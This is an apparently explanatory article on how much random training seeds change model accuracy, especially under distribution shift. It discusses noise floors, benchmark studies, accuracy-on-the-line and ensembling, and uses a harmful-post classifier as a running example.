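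Picard also concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread stayed the same after accuracy stopped rising. Test-set noise would produce the same pattern, and Jordan later attributed about 95 percent of the variance in a similar nine-layer network to noise. Picard says his CIFAR-10 models were roughly on par with the best of 2016. His results are now more useful as a warning about single-run comparisons than as a guide to how much current models vary.

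D'Amour and colleagues made a similar comparison with StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotypes. Each item has a gap and three ways to fill it: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. The overall score, called ICAT, is higher when a model avoids the nonsense option and doesn't consistently prefer the stereotype. The ICAT scores of five copies of BERT that differed only in pretraining seed spanned 3.35 points. That was a wider range than the one across the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

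ICAT is an index, so 3.35 does not mean 3.35 points of accuracy. The stereotype part of the score varied more between seeds than the part that measures whether the model avoids nonsense. D'Amour and colleagues take this as a sign of underspecification, because pretraining rewards sensible completions but only weakly determines which stereotypes a model learns.

### When the published gap is itself small or noisy

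A difference between seeds can exceed a leaderboard gap simply because the gap is trivial. A range of 3.35 over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4. If six equally good recipes all varied that much and the leaderboard tested one model from each, their scores would span about 3.6 on average. The StereoSet result is therefore as much a reason to doubt the ranking as to worry about the seed. Even a reliable gap might not matter in practice, because a leaderboard ranks models even when their differences affect no one.

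Published gains are a good baseline for judging whether a claimed improvement could be luck, but a gain is a useful measure of importance only if someone knows what it is worth. If the company once spent a month labelling posts to gain 1.4 points on the new platform and thought the effort worthwhile, it has reason to care about a 0.72-point gap between seeds.

### Seed spread as a noise floor

A noise floor is the size a difference must exceed before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose two recipes have the same seed spread $s$ and a researcher trains each $K$ times. The difference between their average scores is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about

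$$\frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

This threshold treats $s$ as known, so it should be higher when $s$ is estimated from only a few runs. It also covers only the variation from retraining, with the test questions held fixed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much scores can vary between seeds. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The paper gives the usual sampling error for a test of that size as plus or minus 3.4 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about two and a half times as large, compared with the paper's rough figure of twice.

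Every accuracy effect the researchers had measured was smaller than the 7.7-point range of the three runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. Even that range is a lenient threshold, because with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. The researchers estimate that a 90 percent chance of detecting their 6.3-point effect would require about 11 seeds per recipe, and their 3.2-point effect about 40.

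With only three seeds, however, the paper's 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The three scores also look more like two normal runs and one failure than like ordinary variation. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others.

The floor falls as the number of runs increases. One effect of 6.9 points was still statistically significant ($p = 0.0008$), although it was smaller than the 7.7-point range, because it came from comparing 15 separately trained models. The floor also depends on the measure. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words.

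### Is the floor higher than sampling error?

Earlier results seemed to show that seeds matter less than the choice of test questions. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They found that the standard deviation between seeds was generally well below the 95 percent margin for a single model's score. They argue that a new dataset or setting should be called better only if it improves the score by more than the variation between seeds.

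That comparison makes the seed look less important than it is, because a 95 percent margin is about twice a standard error. Dividing the margins by 1.96 gives a fairer comparison:

| Test | Questions | Seed standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Big Bench (Hard) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
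| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

*Both measures are in points. The standard errors are calculated from the margins that Madaan and colleagues report.*

The seed standard deviation exceeds the standard error on 5 of the 14 listed tests. On those 5, the variation between seeds is unlikely to be only test-set noise, because if errors on different questions are independent, noise alone cannot make the seed standard deviation larger than the standard error.

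The numbers are dated. The models were trained on only 210 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and averaged 1.5 percent on MATH, so the table is weak evidence of how much the scores of stronger models would vary.

Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to measure noise. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter language models that differed in starting weights and ten that differed in data order. They compared the spread of final scores with how much the score fluctuated between the last few saved versions of a single run. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation accounted for 82 percent of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86 percent of the variation in noise from data order. Because measuring this fluctuation also needs no extra training, they use it as their measure of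 noise.

They define signal as the largest difference in score between any two models trained on different datasets, divided by the average score, and scale the noise in the same way. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as larger ones, whereas signal or noise alone predicted little. When choosing a recipe, it is therefore most informative to compare the spread between seeds with the differences between the candidate recipes.

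A high correlation between the variation across seeds and the variation across versions saved late in one run shows that the same benchmarks are noisy by both measures, but not that the two kinds of noise are equal in size. The late versions also share almost all of their training, so they cannot show whether another seed would have collapsed.

Scores also vary with the evaluation seed, which is separate from the training seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random choices made while generating answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points and was largest on two tests with 30 and 40 questions.

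### Why seed variation is not the statistical standard

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* criticises Madaan and colleagues and Heineman and colleagues for judging differences against the variation between training seeds. It argues that this variation "does not correspond to the statistical standard", which is whether a difference would persist on new questions from the same source.

If one recipe gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right with every seed and another always gets 52, the spread across seeds is zero, so any difference between the recipes exceeds it. But the standard error of each score is 5 points, and the order could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

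Conversely, if one seed fails badly in training, its score will differ significantly from the others by the ordinary test, even though the recipe is the same. To see which situation applies, the paper tests every pair of seeds as if they were two competing models. If seeds make no difference, about 5 percent of pairs should differ significantly at the 5 percent level. The share was higher than chance on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and lower on HellaSwag. Madaan and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, with a seed standard deviation above the standard error on Natural Questions and less than half of it on HellaSwag.

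The criticism is right about claims that one model will beat another on new questions. But a claim that one recipe is better than another on a whole kind of data has to allow for retraining as well as for the choice of questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{w}{n}$$

Here $w$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two recipes' average scores, and $n$ is the number of questions. The formula leaves out a smaller term for seeds that do unusually well on particular questions. The seed term is much larger than the question term in the Greek study, but it is zero in the true-or-false example, which leaves only the question term.

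### Predicting accuracy under shift

Some of the gap on the new platform may simply reflect differences that already exist on familiar posts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide a way to estimate how much. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy in distribution. After they rescaled both axes, the points often fell close to a straight line:

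$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The linear fit accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation between ImageNet and a new test set collected in the same way, and 98.4 percent between older and newer satellite images. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

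A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the line predicts. To use the line as a baseline for seeds, the company would fit it to classifiers that vary widely in accuracy, for example because they differ in size or amount of training data. Suppose the slope $\beta$ is 1 and the line passes through the average scores, 94 percent on familiar posts and 82 percent on the new platform. Near those averages, each additional percentage point of accuracy on familiar posts predicts a gain of about 2.2 points on the new platform.

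A genuine spread of 0.10 points on familiar posts then predicts a spread of 0.22 on the new platform, and the typical gap should grow from 0.11 to 0.25 points. So the company should expect part of the sixfold increase in the gap whenever a group of classifiers moves to a harder test. The actual gap of 0.72 points is about three times the predicted one. If the remaining differences are unrelated to accuracy on familiar posts, their spread is about 0.60 points.

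The company should start from the average accuracy on familiar posts when predicting for all ten seeds, rather than calculate a separate prediction from each seed's score. Three quarters of the variance in those scores is test-set noise, and multiplying that noise by 2.2 would add about 0.38 points of error to each prediction.

A close fit across thousands of models doesn't rule out seed differences of this size. If accuracy under shift has a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, a line that explains 99 percent of the variance still leaves a typical error of about 1.5 points.

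Some papers instead use the term effective robustness for a ratio. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) divides accuracy under shift by accuracy in distribution. This ratio can rise even when a classifier does no better than the line predicts. In the company's example, the line predicts that a classifier that improves from 94 to 95 percent on familiar posts will rise from 82.0 to 84.3 percent on the new platform, which would raise the ratio from 0.872 to 0.887.

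Ponnock reports that the two definitions can give opposite results. In image models trained to copy another model's attention patterns, the ratio rose with training length, while robustness measured against a fitted line fell. Training length depended on the seed, because each run stopped when its accuracy levelled off. Among runs that differed only in seed, some stopped 145 epochs later than others. Comparing models at equal in-distribution accuracy avoids the conflict, because the line then gives the same prediction for each model.

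### When the line fails

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95 percent accuracy in distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Accuracy still varied widely after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the seed was not the only cause.

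Higher accuracy in distribution can even accompany lower accuracy under shift. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, started with ten Camelyon17 networks that differed in seed. They retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten epochs. For nearly every original network, more epochs raised accuracy in distribution but lowered it at the new hospital. They found similar trade-offs on four of five further datasets, including one in which models classify scientific abstracts from a later period.

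Their explanation is that training can reward reliance on a feature that becomes misleading after the shift. If most harmful posts on the old platform contain a certain phrase, relying on it improves accuracy there. But if users of the new platform mostly use it harmlessly, the classifiers that rely on it most will do worst.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed such cases because of how they chose their models. When Teney's team plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten original networks on one graph, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the classifiers had similar accuracy in distribution but very different accuracy at the new hospital.

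Label errors can also cause a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. This is a realistic concern for the company because moderators often disagree about which posts are harmful.

Even where the line holds across many kinds of model, it may not help rank seeds. D'Amour and colleagues compared the ordinary test accuracy of their 100 fine-tuned BERT models with their accuracy on sentence-inference stress tests. The rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.43, and most were close to zero. Noise probably explains some of this weakness, because the models' ordinary scores were all within about one point of each other. Either way, choosing the seed with the best ordinary score would not reliably give the best model under shift.

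The 2021 result therefore holds for many shifts but not all. Before using the line as a baseline, the company should check that it fits classifiers tested on the new platform. If the line slopes downward or fits poorly, the raw gap is easier to interpret than the residual.

### The gain from combining several runs

Instead of choosing one seed, the company could run several classifiers on each post and take a majority vote. This can improve the decisions, whereas averaging the classifiers' evaluation scores would only describe their performance more precisely.

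If a share $p$ of seeds gets a particular post wrong, a single classifier misjudges it with probability $p$ and a vote of three with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. The expected gain from voting on that post is

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

Voting helps on posts that most seeds get right, hurts on posts that most get wrong, and changes nothing when all seeds agree.

The company can form all 120 possible groups of three from its ten classifiers and average the groups' scores. Suppose the average is 83.9 percent on the new platform, a gain of 1.9 points. The table compares this with choosing the highest-scoring seed.

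| Option | Expected gain over a random seed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of ten on familiar posts | 0.2 points, if the line holds | No new labels |
| Choose the best of ten on the new platform | 0.7 points | 2,000 labelled posts |
| Take a vote of three | 1.9 points | Three times the running cost |

The seed chosen on the new platform would score about 1.4 points above average on the test posts, but only about half of that lead would carry over to fresh posts, because the rest is noise. If the company can run three classifiers, doing so is more valuable than choosing the best single seed.

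*Pre-training under infinite compute* compares combining seeds with enlarging a single model, for language models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The researchers averaged the outputs of models with 300 million parameters that differed only in seed. They also estimated that a single model's loss, a measure of prediction error, would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit. Averaging just three of the small models gave a lower loss than that. As more models were added, the loss would approach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings tuned for combining. The best settings for a single model were not the best for a group, so a company that combines models it tuned for separate use may underestimate the benefit.

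Running several models on every input takes a lot of compute, but the researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the reduction in loss. Their best group also scored 9 percent higher on three standard benchmarks than their best model trained without the stronger regularisation they recommend, although that figure includes the benefit of the better training settings.

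The benefit of voting may disappear under a shift. If most of the company's classifiers mislabel posts that use the same slang, they will outvote the few that label them correctly. The company should therefore use posts from the new platform to measure the gain from voting.

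## How the importance of seed differences changes with the test data

The company's estimated seed spread of 0.64 points applies to posts from one new platform. The same ten classifiers could differ by much more or much less on posts from a third platform, because a training recipe has a separate seed spread for each kind of data. How much the seed matters therefore depends on which inputs the classifier will receive and in what proportions.

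### One recipe on five collections of pictures

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with identical settings. The copies averaged 71.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images. He also tested them on four other image collections and used his estimator to remove the test-set noise from each spread in accuracy.

| Test set | Contents | Genuine seed spread (points) | Typical gap (points) | Typical gap in 10,000 images |
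|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Validation images | 0.034 | 0.04 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.08 | 8 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings and positions | 0.179 | 0.20 | 20 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons | 0.181 | 0.20 | 20 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 | 0.29 | 29 |

*The typical gaps are calculated from Jordan's spreads.*

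The estimated spread is 7.6 times as wide on sketches as on the validation images, but all these differences are small in percentage points. If accuracies are roughly normal, about one in 170 pairs of runs will differ by more than one point on sketches. Jordan notes that a group of 50 runs will, on average, contain such a pair. This matters mainly to someone searching for the best seed.

Even 1,000 runs do not measure the smallest spreads precisely. On the validation images, the observed spread was 0.118 points, and nearly all of it was noise. The chi-squared method gives an approximate 95 percent interval of 0 to 0.05 points for the genuine spread. Because the ratio of 7.6 could be much higher, it is safer to compare the spreads in points.

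### Corrupted photographs and reordered sentences

D'Amour and colleagues found wider spreads when they corrupted ImageNet's validation images at the benchmark's strongest level. They tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of Jordan's network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a separate image collection.

| Test images | ResNet-50 mean accuracy | ResNet-50 observed spread | BiT mean accuracy | BiT observed spread |
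|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

*Spreads are in points and include test-set noise.*

On pixelated images, two random ResNet-50 runs typically differ by about 2.7 points. Test-set noise can explain little of this, because with 50,000 images and a mean accuracy of 19.7 percent, independent errors could produce a spread of at most 0.18 points. But changing the brightness produced a spread only an eighth as wide as pixelation did, so knowing that the images are corrupted is not enough to predict how much the seed will matter.

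All the BiT runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint, but their accuracies varied more on every altered or unfamiliar test set than on the original images. Some of that variation may come from how the initial weights were set rather than from the seed, because D'Amour and colleagues used three methods, with ten runs of each.

The widest spread comes from a test of grammar. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained model, and only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier changed.

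On ordinary new examples from the MNLI dataset, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Pairs of runs disagreed on 6.9 percent of the 9,815 examples, so noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. For example, "the judge thanked the actor" does not imply "the actor thanked the judge", although both sentences use the same words. On these subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent across runs, with a mean of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Even with 100 independent test sentences, sampling noise could not produce a standard deviation above 4 points.

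In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) selected the ten of these models that did best on HANS sentences where word overlap misleads, and the ten that did worst. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI.

Joining a good run to a bad one at an early layer did almost no harm, but joining them in the last quarter of the network lowered accuracy considerably, which did not happen when both runs were good or both were bad. The runs therefore differed mainly in their later layers, and Brown and colleagues could detect this without shifted data. They compared only the extremes, so the result does not show that all 100 runs fall into two distinct groups.

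### Floors, ceilings and small test sets

The spread between seeds can be narrow because every run fails. On HANS examples that reverse who did what to whom in a passive sentence, all 100 BERT runs scored between 0 and 4 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. This is a floor effect. Scores cannot fall below zero, so runs that get nearly every example wrong can differ only slightly.

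A ceiling effect hides differences between seeds when the word-overlap shortcut happens to give the right answer. A run that relies on the shortcut then scores as well as one that handles the grammar correctly, so the scores can't be used to tell which runs use the shortcut. On most kinds of HANS sentence where the shortcut gives the right answer, average accuracy was 96 percent or higher and the standard deviation was at most 2 points.

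When one recipe's accuracy is very low, comparing seed spreads in points can be misleading. On the low-contrast images, the spread was 0.8 points for ResNet-50 and 1.9 for BiT. But ResNet-50 averaged only 9.1 percent, so its smaller spread does not show that it was more stable than the pretrained BiT. Dividing each spread by $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is mean accuracy as a fraction, converts it approximately to log-odds. This gives 0.097 for ResNet-50 and 0.076 for BiT, which reverses the order. The spread in points still measures the number of affected decisions, but it should be reported with the mean accuracy so that readers can see how much room the scores had to vary.

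The size of the test set can create a false difference in the opposite direction. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images as the validation set. If predictions vary equally on both sets, noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.25 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 0.11 on the validation set. Jordan attributes the wider observed spread on ImageNet-V2 to its smaller size. His estimate of the genuine spread is still twice as high on ImageNet-V2, but the same rough calculation gives an interval of 0 to 0.11 points, so the genuine spread could be the same on both sets.

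### Tables of data about people and colleges

Some shifts don't make the seed noticeably more important. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested models that make predictions from tables of data, such as survey answers or medical records. To check their main results, they trained five types of model on three tasks with three seeds each. The 95 percent confidence intervals of nearly all the scores overlapped between seeds. They report four exceptions among 90 scores, but list five. They conclude that the seed had a minimal effect.

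Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that seeds do not differ, particularly when the test set is small. Three seeds of the FT-Transformer model scored 85.9, 85.0 and 83.0 percent when predicting completion rates at an unfamiliar type of college. Their intervals overlap because each extends about 2 points either way. The intervals also include chance variation in how hard the sampled test examples are, which all three seeds share.

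Pooling the five types of model gives a clearer picture:

| Task | What shifted | Familiar examples | Shifted examples | Spread on familiar data | Spread on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low college completion | Type of institution | 12,320 | 1,352 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 78,628 | 48,878 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 27,052 | 518,622 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

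*Spreads are pooled standard deviations in points, calculated from the scores that Gardner and colleagues report. They include test-set noise.*

Noise could explain the whole increase for colleges, where the shifted test set is small. For hypertension, noise could produce a spread of at most 0.07 points on more than half a million independent examples, which is too little to explain the increase. Seeds therefore seem to have mattered about twice as much after the hypertension shift, although three runs of each model give only a rough estimate.

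The spread between seeds also differs greatly between types of model, which the pooled figures don't show. On the shifted hypertension data, three seeds of CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored between 59.9 and 60.0 percent, while a simple neural network scored between 58.3 and 59.8 percent. Each seed also had its own 100-round search for the best settings, so these differences reflect tuning as well as training.

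Gardner and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for their purpose of comparing 19 methods and measuring how much accuracy they lose under shift. A tuned tree-based model lost 11.2 points on the college task, 4.4 on hypertension and 2.4 on food stamps. The typical gap between seeds was much smaller than each of these losses, but it could still matter to someone choosing between two trained networks.

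### Scores that do not measure accuracy

Some of the largest seed differences involve other measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a spread of 28.8 points in certified robustness, which depends on whether software can prove that a model resists every small change to an input. A model may resist them all even when the software fails to prove it. Certified robustness can also vary between seeds on familiar data, so a wide spread does not show that the seed matters more under shift. A spread of 28.8 points also does not mean that another seed would change 29 decisions in 100.

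To measure how often a chatbot gives harmful replies after fine-tuning, someone has to decide which requests to send and what counts as harmful, and the chatbot may answer the same request differently each time. A difference of 5 percentage points could come from the training seed, the random choices made while generating replies, or a judge's uncertainty about borderline cases. If the requests are deliberately provocative, the difference is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users would receive a harmful reply.

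Such results may matter more than a difference in accuracy, but they need their own baseline. Their spreads are not comparable to Jordan's 0.257 points for sketches, because they measure different things even though the units are the same.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can expose the seed

A simple model offers a possible reason why seeds matter more under some shifts. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, study logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They suppose that the training inputs do not vary in every possible direction, so that they all lie in a smaller space $W$ within the full space of features. They also assume that the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then ends at the weights

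$$\hat{w} = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The training data alone determine $w^*$. The other term is the part of the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that is at right angles to every training input. Each training step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so no step can change that part.

An example with two features shows the effect. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a post contains an insult and −1 otherwise, and let $x_2$ measure how much the post uses the slang of a new platform. Half of the familiar posts contain an insult. Of those, 90 percent are harmful, compared with 10 percent of the rest. None of the familiar posts uses the slang, so $x_2$ is zero for all of them.

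With $y = 1$ for harmful posts and $y = -1$ for harmless ones, each training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}$$

The second component of this sum is always zero because $x_2$ is zero in every training post. Training therefore moves $w_1$ to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, which corresponds to a 90 percent probability of harm when a post contains an insult, but leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value. Every seed makes exactly the same predictions on familiar posts because $w_2$ has no effect when $x_2$ is zero.

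Now suppose that every post on the new platform has $x_2 = 3$, and that insults predict harm as well as before. The classifier flags a post if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive. For a post without an insult, this sum is $-2.20 + 3 = 0.80$ if the seed started with $w_2 = 1$, so the classifier flags the post, but $-2.20 - 3 = -5.20$ if the seed started with $w_2 = -1$, so it does not.

The classifier flags every post on the new platform if $w_2$ is above 0.73 and none if it is below −0.73, scoring 50 percent in either case. Between those values, its answer still depends on the insults, and it scores 90 percent. With starting values drawn from a standard normal distribution, 54 percent of seeds fall in this range.

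| Amount of slang, $x_2$ | Seeds that score 90% | Mean accuracy | Genuine seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 0 points |
| 1 | 97% | 89% | 6.6 points |
| 3 | 54% | 71% | 19.9 points |
| 30 | 6% | 52% | 9.4 points |

The spread across seeds grows as posts become less like the training data, then shrinks when nearly every seed fails. So a larger shift does not always make the choice of seed more important, even in this simple case.

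A direction can also be unconstrained when no feature is missing. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value in training, the data determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, and the difference between the weights stays at its initial value. For example, if word overlap and correct grammar nearly always agree in the training sentences, training does little to determine which one the model relies on, and examples where they disagree can expose a difference between seeds. McCoy and colleagues' similar explanation for their results amounts to underspecification.

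### How well the evidence supports this explanation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift to explain when pretraining helps. A shift is in-support if every new input could reasonably have come from the training source, even if some inputs are now more common. It is out-of-support if some inputs could not have come from that source, such as night photographs for a classifier trained only on daytime ones.

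Their theory implies that starting weights should matter only for inputs outside the support of the training data. They tested this on modified ImageNet pictures with a transformer image classifier. Pretrained models did substantially better than models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on unshifted pictures when the new pictures had unfamiliar tints or were upside down. They had almost no advantage when the shift changed only how common each class was, or removed a link between tint and class present in training.

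These results are about pretrained and random starting weights, whereas Jordan studied different random seeds. He found 13 times as much genuine variance on ImageNet-Sketch as on ImageNet-V2. In his appendix, he takes this as evidence that the theory also applies to neural networks, but in the main text he says the cause is unknown.

Jordan's result agrees with the theory but does not isolate the cause. ImageNet-V2 closely resembles ImageNet, so his comparison does not include a large in-support shift. A stronger test would use a shift that lowers accuracy considerably without introducing any new kind of input. If the theory is right, seeds should differ little under that shift.

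The logistic example also omits weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero at each step and would eventually erase the random value of $w_2$. Jordan's image classifiers used weight decay and still varied. The order of the training posts has no effect on the final weights in the example, but in the experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, changing only the order produced runs that generalised very differently. The theory also does not explain why changing an image's brightness affects the seed spread so much less than pixelating it.

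The company could check this explanation more directly by using Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method for dividing a test set. They trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from shifted ones, then used its output to separate the shifted pictures that resembled ImageNet pictures from those that did not. The company could divide the new platform's posts in the same way and measure the genuine seed spread in each part. If seeds differ mainly on the unfamiliar-looking posts, that would support the explanation and suggest which posts to add to the training data. Both parts would need enough posts to keep the noise low.

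### A good seed on one shift may be ordinary on another

Jordan also checked whether the same runs did well on different collections. The $R^2$ between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was 0.14, meaning that accuracy on one accounted for 14 percent of the variance in accuracy on the other. The $R^2$ was below 0.01 for every other pair, including 0.001 for ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Jordan suggests that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are related because both contain many sketch-like pictures.

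An $R^2$ of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. If someone trains ten runs and keeps the one that scores highest on ImageNet-Sketch, its score there will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its score on ImageNet-R should be about 0.6 standard deviations above average. On ObjectNet, the expected difference is only about 0.05 standard deviations, so choosing a run this way is almost useless for improving ObjectNet performance.

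These figures understate how closely the runs' true accuracies are related, because test-set noise weakens correlations. If noise made up half of the observed variance on each collection, the $R^2$ between true accuracies would be four times as high, which would raise 0.14 to 0.56 but 0.001 only to 0.004.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern among corrupted images. Runs' scores on different corruptions were weakly correlated, and every 95 percent confidence interval for the correlations included zero. With 50 runs, however, an interval usually includes zero unless the correlation exceeds about 0.28, so the study could have missed moderate correlations.

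Some bad runs fail on several kinds of data, as a few seeds did in Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment with pairs of objects. This is more likely when those runs have learned a different solution to the task than when every run has small, unrelated weaknesses.

The company should therefore choose a run by testing all ten on labelled posts from the platform where it will use the classifier. It should keep every run so that it can compare them again on posts from a third platform if it later acquires one. A test set that mixes several platforms can help find a run that does well overall, but the average score may hide a poor result on one of them.

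### Weighting the spread by use

The company will usually run one classifier on posts from both platforms. Let $q$ be the share of posts that come from the new platform. A seed's overall accuracy is

$$a_{\text{all}} = (1-q)\,a_F + q\,a_N$$

where $a_F$ is its accuracy on familiar posts and $a_N$ its accuracy on new ones. If these have genuine seed spreads $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_N$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the overall genuine variance is

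$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = (1-q)^2\sigma_F^2 + q^2\sigma_N^2 + 2q(1-q)\,\rho\,\sigma_F\sigma_N$$

The last term is the covariance term, which is zero when the two accuracies are unrelated. With $\sigma_F = 0.10$ and $\sigma_N = 0.64$, the formula gives the following results.

| Share of posts from the new platform | Overall spread, unrelated accuracies | Typical gap, unrelated accuracies | Overall spread, perfect correlation |
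|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

*All figures are in points.*

Two random seeds typically differ by about 120 decisions in every 100,000 at a 10 percent share, and by about 720 at a 100 percent share. The classifiers are the same in both cases, but the choice between them matters about six times as much at 100 percent.

The company can estimate the covariance from the ten runs' scores on the two platforms. If the two sets of test posts are independent, their noise does not bias this estimate. Ten runs are too few to measure the correlation precisely, but this makes little difference at a 50 percent share, where the overall spread is 0.27 points if the correlation is −1 and 0.37 points if it is 1.

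The uncertainty in $\sigma_N$ is more serious. Its approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 1.5 points. If $\sigma_N$ were 1.5 points and the accuracies were unrelated, the overall spread would be 0.17 points at a 10 percent share and 0.75 points at a 50 percent share.

Weighting also shows how much results from specially designed tests affect overall accuracy. The standard deviation of 17 points on subject-object swaps is alarming if a system has to handle many such sentences. If they make up 1 percent of its inputs, they contribute only 0.17 points to the spread in overall accuracy. Mistakes on these rare sentences still matter, however, if each one has serious consequences.

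When posts come from more than two sources, the variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = \sum_i q_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} q_iq_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

Weak correlations between sources make it harder to find a seed that is good everywhere, but they also reduce the spread in overall accuracy. If four new platforms each supplied a quarter of the posts and each had a genuine spread of 0.64 points, the overall spread would be 0.32 points with uncorrelated accuracies and 0.64 with perfectly correlated ones. Users who post on only one platform do not benefit from this averaging, because the accuracy they get still has a spread of 0.64 points across seeds.

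Suppose the company doesn't know the future mix but thinks the new platform is equally likely to supply 10 or 50 percent of posts. At the average share of 30 percent, the formula gives an overall spread of 0.20 points if accuracies are unrelated. Averaging the variances for the two possible shares gives a larger spread, 0.24 points, because the variance rises faster than the share does. A calculation based only on the average share therefore understates the risk.

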